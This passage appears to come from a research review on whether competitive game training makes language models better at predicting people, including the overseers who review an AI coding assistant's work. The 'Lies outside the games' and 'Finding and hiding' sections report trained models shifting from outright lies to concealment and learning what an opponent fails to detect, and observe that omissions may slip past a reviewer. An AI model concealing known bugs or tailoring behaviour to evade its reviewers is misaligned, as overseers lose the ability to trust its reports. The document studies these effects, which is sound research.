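where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li and Liu call this a free-energy account because physics uses the same formula for how likely a system is to be in each energy state.

Suppose the assistant considers its reviewer's past comments in one attempt out of 1,000, and those attempts earn one point more than the others. With *β* = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of considering the comments by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so they go from 999 to 1 against to about 22 to 1 in favor. The assistant would seem to have gained a new ability, although it already had it before training.

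In this formula, a response with zero probability stays at zero. But language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from "capability creation" using what they call accessible support, the behaviors a model can practically produce on a finite budget. Elicitation happens within that support. Capability creation, which includes both composition and acquisition, extends it.

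Some behaviors lie behind a "barrier", a series of individually unlikely steps. Li and Liu argue that rewarding only the final result is not enough to reach these behaviors, and that training also needs something like search, rewards for intermediate steps or interaction with an environment. Their position paper has no experiments, but *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) offers some support. A small model produced a target behavior about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only the final result failed to teach it the behavior, while rewarding each correct step raised its success rate to nearly 50%.

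The formula fits self-play less well because it requires a given response to always earn the same reward. As the opponent improves, a bluff that used to win may start to lose, and the players reach positions that neither would have met earlier.

### Qu's two measurements

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes two measurements to take before training, to predict what reinforcement learning can do. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces complete, correct solutions within a realistic number of attempts. Qu estimates it with pass@k at the largest practical *k*. Primitive coverage is how well the model carries out each component of a solution when told exactly what to do, measured as the success rate on the weakest component.

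If coverage and support are both high, reinforcement learning should mainly amplify what the model already does. High coverage with low support means that the model has the parts but rarely combines them. If both are low, the model probably lacks some of the parts. High support with low coverage suggests that the researchers picked the wrong components or tested them badly.

Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations and included both F and G. Qu taught three small models different combinations of skills, then gave each the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning, with a reward only for fully correct solutions. These are some of the results on 150 held-out problems:

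| Model | Taught beforehand | pass@64 before (%) | pass@1 before (%) | pass@1 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 18.0 | 6.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 89.3 | 75.1 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F only, plus 300 combined examples | 3.3 | 0.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |
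| Gemma-3-1B | F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 47.6 |

The two Qwen models that had learned F and G separately could perform each operation almost perfectly. But they never produced a complete solution, so they earned no reward in training and did not improve. A hundred examples combining the two operations were enough for them to start improving.

Gemma also solved none of the test problems before training, but it still improved. Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. Training could reinforce those rare successes, so a score of zero on a test set does not prove that there is nothing to reinforce.

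Other experiments also show that reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly on problems with four nested string functions stayed below 3%. Examples of combined functions brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learns a new action only after that action has won in enough groups of attempts. Researchers can calculate the required number of groups before training.

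Primitive coverage is the weaker of Qu's measurements. The Qwen3 model that had learned G only from combined examples scored zero when asked to perform G alone, but used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that coverage predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't already predict.

Self-play also differs from Qu's setup in that one side always wins a zero-sum game without draws, however badly both play, so the model always has some wins to learn from. But it can win without modeling its opponent, so training will strengthen opponent modeling only if the model sometimes does it during the games and wins more often when it does.

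### Why pass@k fails on verdicts

None of these experiments tested how well a model predicts people. Pass@k would be a poor measure of that ability, because many questions about people have only a few possible answers. For example, a reviewer either accepts or rejects a change, so guessing by coin flip gives a pass@k of 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is over 99.9% at *k* = 10.

The table compares a coin flip with two versions of the assistant that always give the same answer about the same change. The Brier scores (lower is better) use each forecaster's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

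| Forecaster | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 0.250 |
| Assistant before the games | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0.236 |
| Assistant after the games | 71% | 71% | 71% | 0.206 |

At pass@2, the coin already scores higher than both versions of the assistant, while the Brier score ranks all three correctly. If training made a model's answers more consistent as well as more accurate, its pass@k at large *k* could fall. That would look like the crossover Yue and colleagues found, even though the model had lost no ability.

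Researchers can avoid this by scoring the probability a model gives to "accept" against the reviewer's verdict. They should also rescale both models' forecasts, using a separate set of decisions, before comparing them. A base model might give a 52% chance of acceptance to every change the reviewer accepts and 48% to every change they reject. Its Brier score would be a poor 0.23, although its forecasts separate the two groups perfectly. Training that only made those forecasts more extreme would improve the score without adding any knowledge of the reviewer.

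Guessing is less of a problem in open-ended tasks, such as writing an explanation that persuades a reviewer. But one reviewer cannot judge 256 versions of the same explanation as if each were the first.

### The parts of an overseer model

To apply Qu's approach to the assistant, researchers would have to break its task into components. These could plausibly be recalling what reviewers generally value, inferring this reviewer's standards from past comments, predicting the verdict, and choosing what to submit.

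They could test each component by supplying the output of the earlier ones. For the forecast, they would state the reviewer's standards and ask how likely this reviewer is to accept a particular change. For the choice, they would give the chance of approval for two versions of a change and ask which to submit. If the assistant scored 90%, 60%, 85% and 95% on the four tests (invented figures), its coverage would be 60%, and inferring standards would be its weakest component.

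Qu also suggests giving a model the first steps of a correct solution and measuring how much better it finishes. Xie and colleagues did something similar by giving GPT-5.4 its opponent's true belief, and the model's choices improved sharply. A real reviewer's standards are harder to supply, because reviewers may not be able to state them fully. Simulated reviewers with known rules would make the test cleaner, though less like real oversight.

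The components may come from different sources. An assistant can't learn what code reviewers value from negotiation games that contain no code, so that knowledge must come from text or other training. It could have learned to infer a person's standards from either the games or text, since the network in Andreas's experiment learned to infer an author's type just by predicting documents.

### Five explanations of a gain

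When a model handles its overseers better after competitive training, at least five explanations are possible:

1. **An elicited human model.** The starting checkpoint could already predict reviewers from what it had learned from text, and the games made it do so more reliably. In that case its rescaled forecasts should be nearly as good before the games as after, at least when the prompt tells it to consider the reviewer. Other training that rewards attention to people should produce much the same gain.

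2. **An inherited human model newly connected to action.** The model already made good forecasts and has now learned to use them when it chooses what to submit. This is a form of composition. Approvals should rise while forecast scores stay flat. Showing the starting checkpoint its own forecasts, with an instruction to act on them, should recover much of the gain. This explanation cannot account for the assistant's nine points, which measure prediction, but it could explain a rise in approvals.

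3. **A new general skill at inferring opponents.** The games taught the model to work out what a particular player wants from what that player does. The gain should grow with the number of past comments the model sees and disappear when researchers hide them. It should also extend to standards that human text is unlikely to describe, such as those of a simulated reviewer who rejects every change with an even number of lines.

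4. **Habits fitted to the training opponents.** If negotiation partners usually refused the first offer, the assistant may now expect reviewers to reject a first submission. The gain should then depend on how closely a reviewer resembles those partners, and could turn into a loss with a more lenient one. Training against different opponents should produce different habits. SPIRAL's fixed-opponent run, which learned to beat Gemini but did no better on other tests, may be an example.

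5. **Better format, rule-following or general reasoning, with no better model of anyone.** The gain should be just as large on questions that involve no person, such as whether a change will pass its automated tests. It should not depend on who the reviewer is, and training on mathematics might produce it too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training runs mainly taught a model to lay out its answers in a way that brought out existing ability, while longer runs added modest improvements in reasoning.

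A model may also have learned from text how to model individuals, so a gain that depends on past comments does not prove that the games taught a new skill. The test with the reviewer who rejects even-numbered changes helps here only if researchers also run it on the starting checkpoint. If the checkpoint can work out the rule when prompted to look for one, the games did not create the skill. If it fails under every prompt they try, a new skill is more plausible, although an untried prompt might still have elicited it.

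Several explanations can be true at once. Measuring how much each contributes to the gain would require an experiment that varies both the games and the pretraining text. Comparing the network's activations before and after training could help show whether it reuses old mechanisms.

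## What pretrained models already predict about people

If the coding assistant inherited its ability from text, the model should already predict reviewers fairly well before competitive training. Researchers test this with a base-model comparison. They collect decisions people have already made, ask the versions from before and after that training to predict them, and score each version's predictions against the actual decisions.

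### Reading a forecast from the next token

Researchers can read a base model's forecast of a reviewer's decision from its next-token probabilities. A base model only continues documents and may not answer a direct question, so they write out the situation as a document that stops just before the decision. If the model then gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the other 0.10 going to tokens that are not decisions, its forecast of acceptance is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60.

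Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to text doesn't require the model to follow instructions or describe its own expectations. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared this method with asking models questions about language and found that the answers were generally less accurate than the probabilities. A model can therefore fail a question about something it has learned. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found that demanding test formats lower scores most in models with fewer parameters and less training data.

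### Base models and their post-trained versions

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses token probabilities to compare open models in 120 pairs, each with a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. Post-training here means all training after pretraining, typically instruction tuning combined with training on human preferences. The study therefore covers the step from a base model to the kind of checkpoint where competitive training typically starts.

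The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In persuasion, which lasts 20 rounds, a seller describes a product to a buyer, who decides whether to buy it. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item that each values privately. In the repeated matrix games, which last ten rounds, both players choose between two actions at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. All the people played against language models. Those in the first three games did not know this, and those in the matrix games knew only that it was possible.

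For each game, Shapira and colleagues calculated the correlation between each model's forecasts and the human choices, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They ran the same comparison on single-round matrix games and on choices between two lotteries, where they compared forecasts with the share of people who chose each option.

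| Decisions to predict | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining (1,788 decisions) | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion (3,180) | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation (1,182) | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games (3,900) | 81 | 13 |
| All four games | 213 | 22 |
| First round of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation | 88 | 130 |
| Later rounds of the same three games | 169 | 13 |
| Single-round matrix games | 14 | 57 |
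| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The 235 comparisons are about half of the possible 480. Shapira and colleagues left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without these filters, the base models still won 380 to 100, a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead of nearly 10 to 1. The pairs are also not independent evidence, since 32 of them are Qwen models and all of them predicted the same people.

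Prompt format does not explain the result. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and post-trained models received the chat layout they were trained on. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat layout, which the base models had not been trained to use.

Changing the instructions didn't close the gap either. When the prompt told both models to predict what a participant had decided, base models still predicted better in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. The first of the five explanations is that games make a model use its human model more reliably, and if that is right, competition would restore accuracy that a simple instruction did not.

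Even the best base models predicted people's bargaining choices only modestly well, with a correlation of about 0.45, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation. Some post-trained models did worse than having no information. Llama-3-70B's correlation fell from 0.35 as a base model to −0.36 after post-training, so its forecasts tended to be in the wrong direction. Reversing them would give a correlation of 0.36, as good as the base model's, so the post-trained model still contained information about people. Reversing the forecasts would not help Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.03.

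### Why the advantage depends on history

Post-trained models did better than base models in first rounds, single-round games and lotteries, so post-training had not simply damaged their ability to predict people. Shapira and colleagues argue that it moves forecasts toward what people approve of or what theory recommends. As evidence, they compare forecasts for single-round games with each game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. Human choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, so theory was a fairly good guide to what people did. The post-trained models' forecasts correlated with it more strongly than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28). The base models were better over many rounds, where people also retaliate, return favors and react to broken promises.

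The base models' advantage appeared only when the prompt included earlier moves. The base models may have been better at using what a particular player had already done, which is close to opponent modeling, or better at predicting how people in general react to such a history. Shapira and colleagues don't determine which. In either case, post-training weakened an ability that negotiation games would also reward, so a post-trained model could appear to learn from those games something its base version could already do.

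The loss varies a great deal with the task. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, but the average difference was only 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The difference grew across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Training that starts from a newer post-trained checkpoint may therefore have more predictive ability to recover.

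Later training can also make a model better at predicting people than its base version. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from some of these experiments. On tasks outside its training set, it predicted people better than the base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The fine-tuning used records of what people did and involved no competition against an opponent.

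### Comparing three checkpoints

If post-training has made the starting checkpoint worse at predicting people, competition may only restore what the base model could do. Testing the model just before and just after the games would show a gain whether the ability was restored or newly learned. Researchers therefore need to test the base model, the starting checkpoint and the competitively trained model. In SPIRAL's main experiment, self-play began from a base model, so the first two were the same.

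Suppose researchers test the coding assistant on 200 code changes, with the same past comments from the reviewer in every prompt. These figures are invented:

| Version | Verdicts predicted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 144 | 72% |
| Starting checkpoint | 124 | 62% |
| After the games | 142 | 71% |

The trained model scores nine points higher than the starting checkpoint but no higher than the base model. Instruction tuning apparently lowered the score by ten points, and training on the games restored nine of them. If the base model had scored 66% instead, recovery could account for only four of the nine points, and the other five would be a gain over the base model.

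Similar totals can come from different skills, so researchers should also compare which changes each version gets right. The starting checkpoint got 76 changes wrong. Suppose the base model got 36 of those right and the trained model got 28 of them right. If these successes were unrelated, both models would get about 28 × 36/76 ≈ 13 of the same changes right. An overlap of 25 would suggest that the trained model is using knowledge already in the base model, while an overlap of 13 would suggest that it learned something else from the games and that the similar scores are a coincidence. Some changes are easier for any model, though, so the overlap could exceed 13 without any shared knowledge.

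The sample also has to be large enough. With 200 changes, each accuracy has a standard error of about three points, so the trained model's true accuracy could be several points higher than the base model's.

### When a base model looks ignorant

Researchers can easily underestimate what a base model knows by testing it badly, and may then mistake recovery of that knowledge for new learning. Shapira and colleagues used prompts that ended in an unfinished data record with a blank for the decision. When they replaced that ending with a plain "Answer:", the probability that the base models assigned to permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

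How researchers obtain a model's forecast can even change which version of the model looks better. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models on 59 questions from a survey of Americans' economic opinions. In one test, the model answered many times as if it were a survey participant, and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, it stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average error for the largest pair, two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models. The error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey.

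| Forecaster | Answering as a participant | Stating the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Post-trained model | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The second column shows that the model still knew about public opinion after post-training and could state it more accurately than before, although the first column alone suggests that post-training destroyed much of this knowledge. If competitive training then improved the model's answers as a participant, the model would not need to have learned anything new about people.

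*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers have made the reverse mistake when they find post-trained models inaccurate as simulated people and blame language models in general, without checking whether post-training was responsible.

A fair comparison would try several formats for each checkpoint, choose the best one on a separate set of decisions, and score all three versions on new decisions. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that reading the next token can favor an option because of its position in the list, so researchers should vary the order. Reading the next token also gives a model no room to reason before it answers. Since competitive training often rewards written reasoning, researchers should test each version with and without it.

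### When mentalizing appears during pretraining

Researchers can test copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining to see when theory of mind (also called mentalizing) appears. Two studies did this with 192 short passages based on the false-belief test from child psychology. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compare the model's probabilities for "garage" and "fridge". In other versions, David watches Marta move the wine, so the correct answer is "fridge".

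*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested two families of open models. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance at every size. Among the OLMo 2 models, trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens, the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved toward the end of the main pretraining stage, but the 1-billion version did not. The ability seems to need both a large enough model and a great deal of text.

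Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, dated the first above-chance results in OLMo 2 earlier, to 12.5% of the way through the training data. They also checked that the test passages did not appear in that data. These are their accuracies at the end of pretraining, where guessing would give 50%:

| Did David see the move? | Ending | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
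|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| No | "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Yes | "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Yes | "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The 13-billion-parameter model usually chose the garage after "thinks" even when David had watched Marta move the wine (third row), so its excellent result in the first row is misleading. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model had learned an association from text, where writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that may be wrong. Rivière and colleagues found that the same model made this mistake even about Marta, who had moved the wine herself.

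Text alone can therefore produce sensitivity to what other people know, along with shortcuts that imitate it. How much a model can still learn from competition depends on what it learned in pretraining. Even if games improved mentalizing in a model like Pythia, which showed none, a model trained on far more text might not improve comparably.

Rivière and colleagues found that post-training markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers when David had missed the move and the passage ended "goes to get". Post-training can thus improve one part of a human model and weaken another, so a single overall score for each checkpoint could miss both changes.

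### Answers the model may have read

A base model can also score well because its pretraining text included the test decisions or discussions of them. The score would then measure memory. If further training taught the model a new skill that brought it up to the same score, that skill would look like recovery of an ability the base model already had.

Exposure to the test material during training is unlikely to explain the bargaining result. Shapira and colleagues took those games from a benchmark published in 2024, after the 2023 release of Mistral 7B, and the base version of that model reached a correlation of 0.43, against 0.06 and 0.03 for two post-trained versions. The results on their single-round matrix games are more open to doubt, because textbooks and papers discuss such games at length. Kouwenhoven and colleagues could search for exact copies of their passages, but the false-belief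 test is famous, and the training text almost certainly included similar ones. For the coding assistant, the simplest precaution is to use verdicts that the reviewer gave after the model's training text was collected.

### From game players to overseers

Predicting people in games differs from predicting overseers, because a reviewer has no payoff table and isn't trying to beat the assistant. The persuasion games come closest to review. The seller may know whether the product is good, as an assistant may know about a weakness in its code, and the buyer has to decide how much to trust the seller's description. At predicting people in these games, base models won by 14.5 to 1 when the seller knew the product's quality and by 2.3 to 1 when the seller did not.

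*Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar game in which an expert shows a person one review of a hotel and the person decides whether to go. Language models played the person's part, and a simple predictor was trained on their choices. With enough of this artificial data, the predictor was more accurate about real people's choices than one trained on human choices, although its probabilities were less reliable. Accuracy dropped when the language models could see only the last one or two rounds, so the usefulness of their choices as training data depended partly on the models reacting to the expert's record as people do.

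Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to reproduce the decisions of real judges. They used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and described how the judge in each court session weighed evidence with a formula known as Grether's model:

odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^*β* × (odds of guilt before)^*α*

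The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. With *α* = *β* = 1, this is Bayes' rule. If the odds of guilt start even and the evidence is three times as likely under guilt, the odds become 3 to 1, a 75% chance of guilt. A judge with *β* = 2 overreacts to the evidence and reaches 9 to 1, or 90%.

Given these numbers for each session, seven language models matched between 55% and 80% of the real verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, matching 80.2%, compared with 71.1% when the prompt described the judge's tendencies in words. But Cheng and colleagues estimated the numbers from the same sessions they used for scoring, so the match could be worse on new trials. The rates should also be compared with a simple baseline. If 75% of the trials ended in conviction, for example, always predicting conviction would match 75% of the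 verdicts. The records are public, so the models may have read some of the verdicts during training. All seven models were also post-trained, so the experiment does not show what their base versions could do.

An overseer's past decisions may help a model predict their next one more than personal details do. When Binz and colleagues added details such as a participant's age, gender, nationality and education to the prompt, both base and post-trained models hardly changed their predictions of that person's responses. A test of the coding assistant should therefore give all three checkpoints the reviewer's earlier verdicts and comments.

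## Removing the competition from the training

Comparing checkpoints can show that the coding assistant predicts its reviewer better after the negotiation games than its base model did, but not that competition caused the improvement. The same training also gave the assistant thousands of updates, practice at following rules, and rewards for reasoning before it acts. To find out which parts of the training mattered, researchers can train several copies of the same starting checkpoint and leave something different out of each. Each copy is one arm of the experiment.

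### What each arm leaves out

In the assistant's case, self-play on negotiation games raised accuracy from 62% to 71%. These arms would help to isolate the part that competition played:

| Arm | What it leaves out | If accuracy also reaches 71% | If accuracy stays near 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt to consider the reviewer | All further training | The model already had the ability | Another prompt, or other training, might still bring it out |
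| Imitation of winning players | Trial and error | The model did not need to compete itself | Copying these winners is not enough |
| Reinforcement learning on single-player puzzles, with equal compute | The other player | The gain needs neither a new skill at inferring opponents nor habits fitted to them | Practice at general reasoning does not explain the gain |
| Reinforcement learning on games where modeling the opponent cannot help | Any benefit from predicting the opponent | Playing games is enough, without a reward for prediction | Better format and rule-following do not explain the gain |
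| Reinforcement learning against one fixed opponent | An opponent that improves | The gain does not need self-play | The gain depends on which opponents the model meets |

If only the negotiation games produce the gain, rewards for predicting the other player probably matter. But even with the full set, we can't tell whether those rewards created a new ability or brought out a human model that text had already supplied.

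Modeling the opponent cannot help in a sealed-bid second-price auction. Each player submits one secret bid for an item, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 60 to the assistant. If the other player bids 45, a bid of 60 wins and earns a profit of 15, and no other bid could earn more. If the other player bids 70, the assistant could win only by paying 70, which would lose it 10. A bid of 60 is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the opponent does. The assistant still has an opponent and rules to follow, but it gains nothing from forecasting the opponent's bid. This holds only if the assistant is rewarded for its own profit. If it were rewarded for finishing ahead, it could gain by raising the price the other player pays, and forecasting would help again.

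Equal compute is hard to arrange because the same number of games can provide very different amounts of feedback. In one common method, the model plays the same starting position eight times, and the update compares each result with the average of the eight. If the model wins or loses all eight games, it learns nothing from the results. This happens less than 1% of the time to a model that wins half its games, but about 66% of the time to one that wins 95% of them. Researchers should therefore match the arms on tokens and updates, and report how often the results within a group of games differed.

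SPIRAL already had two of these arms, the training on mathematics problems and the training against a fixed opponent.

### Games with hidden roles

He et al. compared a prompt, imitation and several forms of competitive training in six group games in which a majority has to find hidden players, who have to avoid detection. They trained Qwen3-4B on three of the games and kept the other three for testing. In Werewolves, one of the training games, two werewolves know each other, but the four villagers don't know who the werewolves are. One villager, the Seer, secretly learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. By day, everyone speaks and then votes on whom to execute. In Chameleon, one of the test games, all players but one know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the one who doesn't know the word tries to blend in.

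In the prompting arm, He and colleagues gave the untrained model a strategy playbook for each game. GPT-5 had written these playbooks from records of the model's own play. In the imitation arm, they fine-tuned the model on the winning side's turns from 292 games played by two OpenAI models and Gemma-3-27B, a larger open model from Google.

The competitive arm started from the imitation checkpoint and added 180 updates of reinforcement learning. The model played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation checkpoint played its teammates, and Gemma played the other side. The reward was for winning, with a penalty for moves the game could not read. In the final test, each version played a whole team against Gemma, in 360 games of each kind:

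| Version of Qwen3-4B | Win rate on training games (%) | Win rate on held-out games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| Written playbook | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| Imitation of winners | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 54.4 |

Win rates on the training games rose by 48 points in total, and 23 of those points came from imitation, before the model had competed. On the held-out games, only reinforcement learning made more of a difference than chance could explain. Imitation and the playbooks did not, even though the playbooks covered those games too.

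Trouble with the rules cannot explain that last step, because the imitation checkpoint made no malformed moves in the training games and only 0.6% of its moves in the held-out games were malformed. But He and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning without an opponent, so general practice at reasoning could account for part of the gain.

The 15-point gain on held-out games is probably also overstated, because He and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on those games. When they repeated the run, the held-out win rate reached 51.4% after 60 updates but fell to 38.1% by 180, slightly below the imitation checkpoint. Ten runs with half as many games per update all finished above the imitation checkpoint, but their final win rate averaged 45.8%, a gain of about six points.

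No humans played in these games or rated the model's behavior. The study measured how well the model played against other models and did not collect forecasts from it.

### Finding and hiding

He and colleagues also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had never met in training, and reported the two roles separately. These win rates cover all six games:

| Role and opponent | No training (%) | Imitation (%) | 180 updates (%) | 240 updates (%) |
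|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, against Gemma | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
| Finding, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Hiding, against Gemma | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
| Hiding, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

As a finder, the model gained about as much against the new opponent, Qwen3.8, as against Gemma. As a hider, it gained 22 points against Gemma and none against Qwen3.8. With 360 games per figure, the test could have missed a gain of a few points, but not one of 22.

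Of the two, hiding is more like handling an overseer, because a hidden player has to anticipate what will make the others suspicious. The model apparently learned what Gemma fails to detect. If the coding assistant learned in the same way, it might do better only with reviewers who resemble its training opponents.

The finders' gain did carry over, but it may come more from teamwork than from reading the hidden players. In Werewolves, the share of the Seer's speeches that announced an inspection rose from 35% to 63%, and the share of rounds in which the villagers voted unanimously rose from 35% to 64%. In one game, the Seer complained that two players were pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated the complaint word for word, so Shirley referred to herself by name. They all then voted out a werewolf.

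In these tests the same model played every villager, so a habit of copying the first speaker was enough to coordinate the team and would work against any opponent. Votes for the hidden player also rose from 47% to 64% in the held-out games. Better detection, better agreement or both could explain the rise.

A tournament of 17 games offers a further check. He and colleagues rated the models by Elo, a score calculated from results against other rated players. Reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's rating by 42 points, and the gain came from the hidden-role games. Its ratings did not change significantly in bluffing or matrix games, where a general skill at inferring what opponents will do should have helped.

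### Self-play and training for too long

He and colleagues also tried self-play, with the model controlling both teams. After 40 updates, it won 68.6% of the training games against Gemma, though it had not played Gemma during reinforcement learning. Training against Gemma produced a 68.1% win rate at the same point, so the early gain did not depend on practice against that particular opponent. Self-play collapsed near update 90, with the model's replies running on until they hit the length limit. Restarting the run did not help.

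In SPIRAL, by contrast, self-play on poker improved general reasoning, while training against a fixed Gemini opponent did not. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify why their results conflict. SPIRAL used two-player games and usually started from a base model, while He and colleagues used teams and started from an imitation checkpoint. Neither result supports a general rule that self-play teaches more than training against a fixed opponent.

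Longer training against Gemma caused a different problem. Between 180 and 240 updates, the win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% on the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% on the held-out games. Most of this drop came from the hidden roles. A caught Chameleon can still win by naming the secret word, and the model's success rate at this fell from 92% to 37%. In one game it said "I need to eat some cheese" and guessed its own clue, "moo", as the secret word.

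If researchers had tested only the final checkpoint, they might have concluded that competition teaches almost nothing that carries over. A comparison between arms should therefore test each arm at several points in training. It should also choose checkpoints using one set of held-out games and report results on another, which He and colleagues acknowledge they did not do.

### Lies outside the games

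To test whether deception learned in the games carried over to ordinary conversation, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, which gives an assistant a reason to hide bad news, such as a product defect, from the person it is talking to. Another language model, GPT-6-Luna, played the person and judged the 290 dialogues.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful (%) | Partly deceptive (%) | Outright false (%) |
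|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| Imitation of winners | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| 180 updates | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| 240 updates | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Reinforcement learning made outright falsehoods rarer, but partial lies (concealing or equivocating) replaced them, and the share of truthful dialogues did not change significantly. The model changed similarly inside the games. As a hidden player, it stated fewer known falsehoods, but the share of its speeches that accused someone it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%, and to 40% with longer training. The other players can't disprove such an accusation from the game's record.

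This change could be worse for an overseer. If a coding assistant falsely says its tests passed, a reviewer can find out by running them, but the reviewer may not notice if the assistant leaves out a known bug. The change also does not show that the model had become better at predicting what a listener would believe, because it may have learned only that it loses games when it tells lies that can be checked.

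### When a prompt falls short

The playbook raised the win rate on training games by 8 points, while imitation and reinforcement learning together raised it by 48. That gap does not prove that the training gave the model a new ability.

A prompt's effect is limited by the model's ability to follow it. A small model given an instruction to check each accusation against the voting record may still fail to do so three turns later. Reinforcement learning directly changes the probabilities of the model's behaviors, so it can make a rare behavior the usual one, as Li and Liu's formula shows. The untrained model already won a third of these games, so training had plenty of successes to reinforce. The playbook outperformed the other prompts that He and colleagues tried, but they could try only a limited number.

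A prompt that matches the performance gained from reinforcement learning is much more informative, provided it does not supply the missing skill. Telling the assistant to consider the reviewer adds no knowledge, but a playbook from GPT-5 might, because it can contain strategies that a 4-billion-parameter model would never have worked out. Imitating stronger players has the same problem, because it can teach a new ability as well as bring out an existing one.

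A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the starting checkpoint on its own winning turns, which it could already produce. If the resulting model performed as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning, the better explanation would be that reinforcement learning elicited an existing ability. If it performed much worse, as in the experiments with nested string functions, that would be stronger evidence of a new ability than a failed prompt alone.

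### Losing by illegal moves

A model can also lose games by breaking the rules, and training that stops this will seem to have improved its play. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach small models tic-tac-toe. The models saw one board at a time and earned a reward for naming a best move, which a program found by searching every possible continuation. Their training included no opponent for them to model.

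Nagar and Tan then entered the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in a tournament of complete games, where an illegal or unreadable move meant an immediate loss:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 160 | 154 |
| Games forfeited | 121 | 0 |
| Elo rating | 1287 | 1525 |

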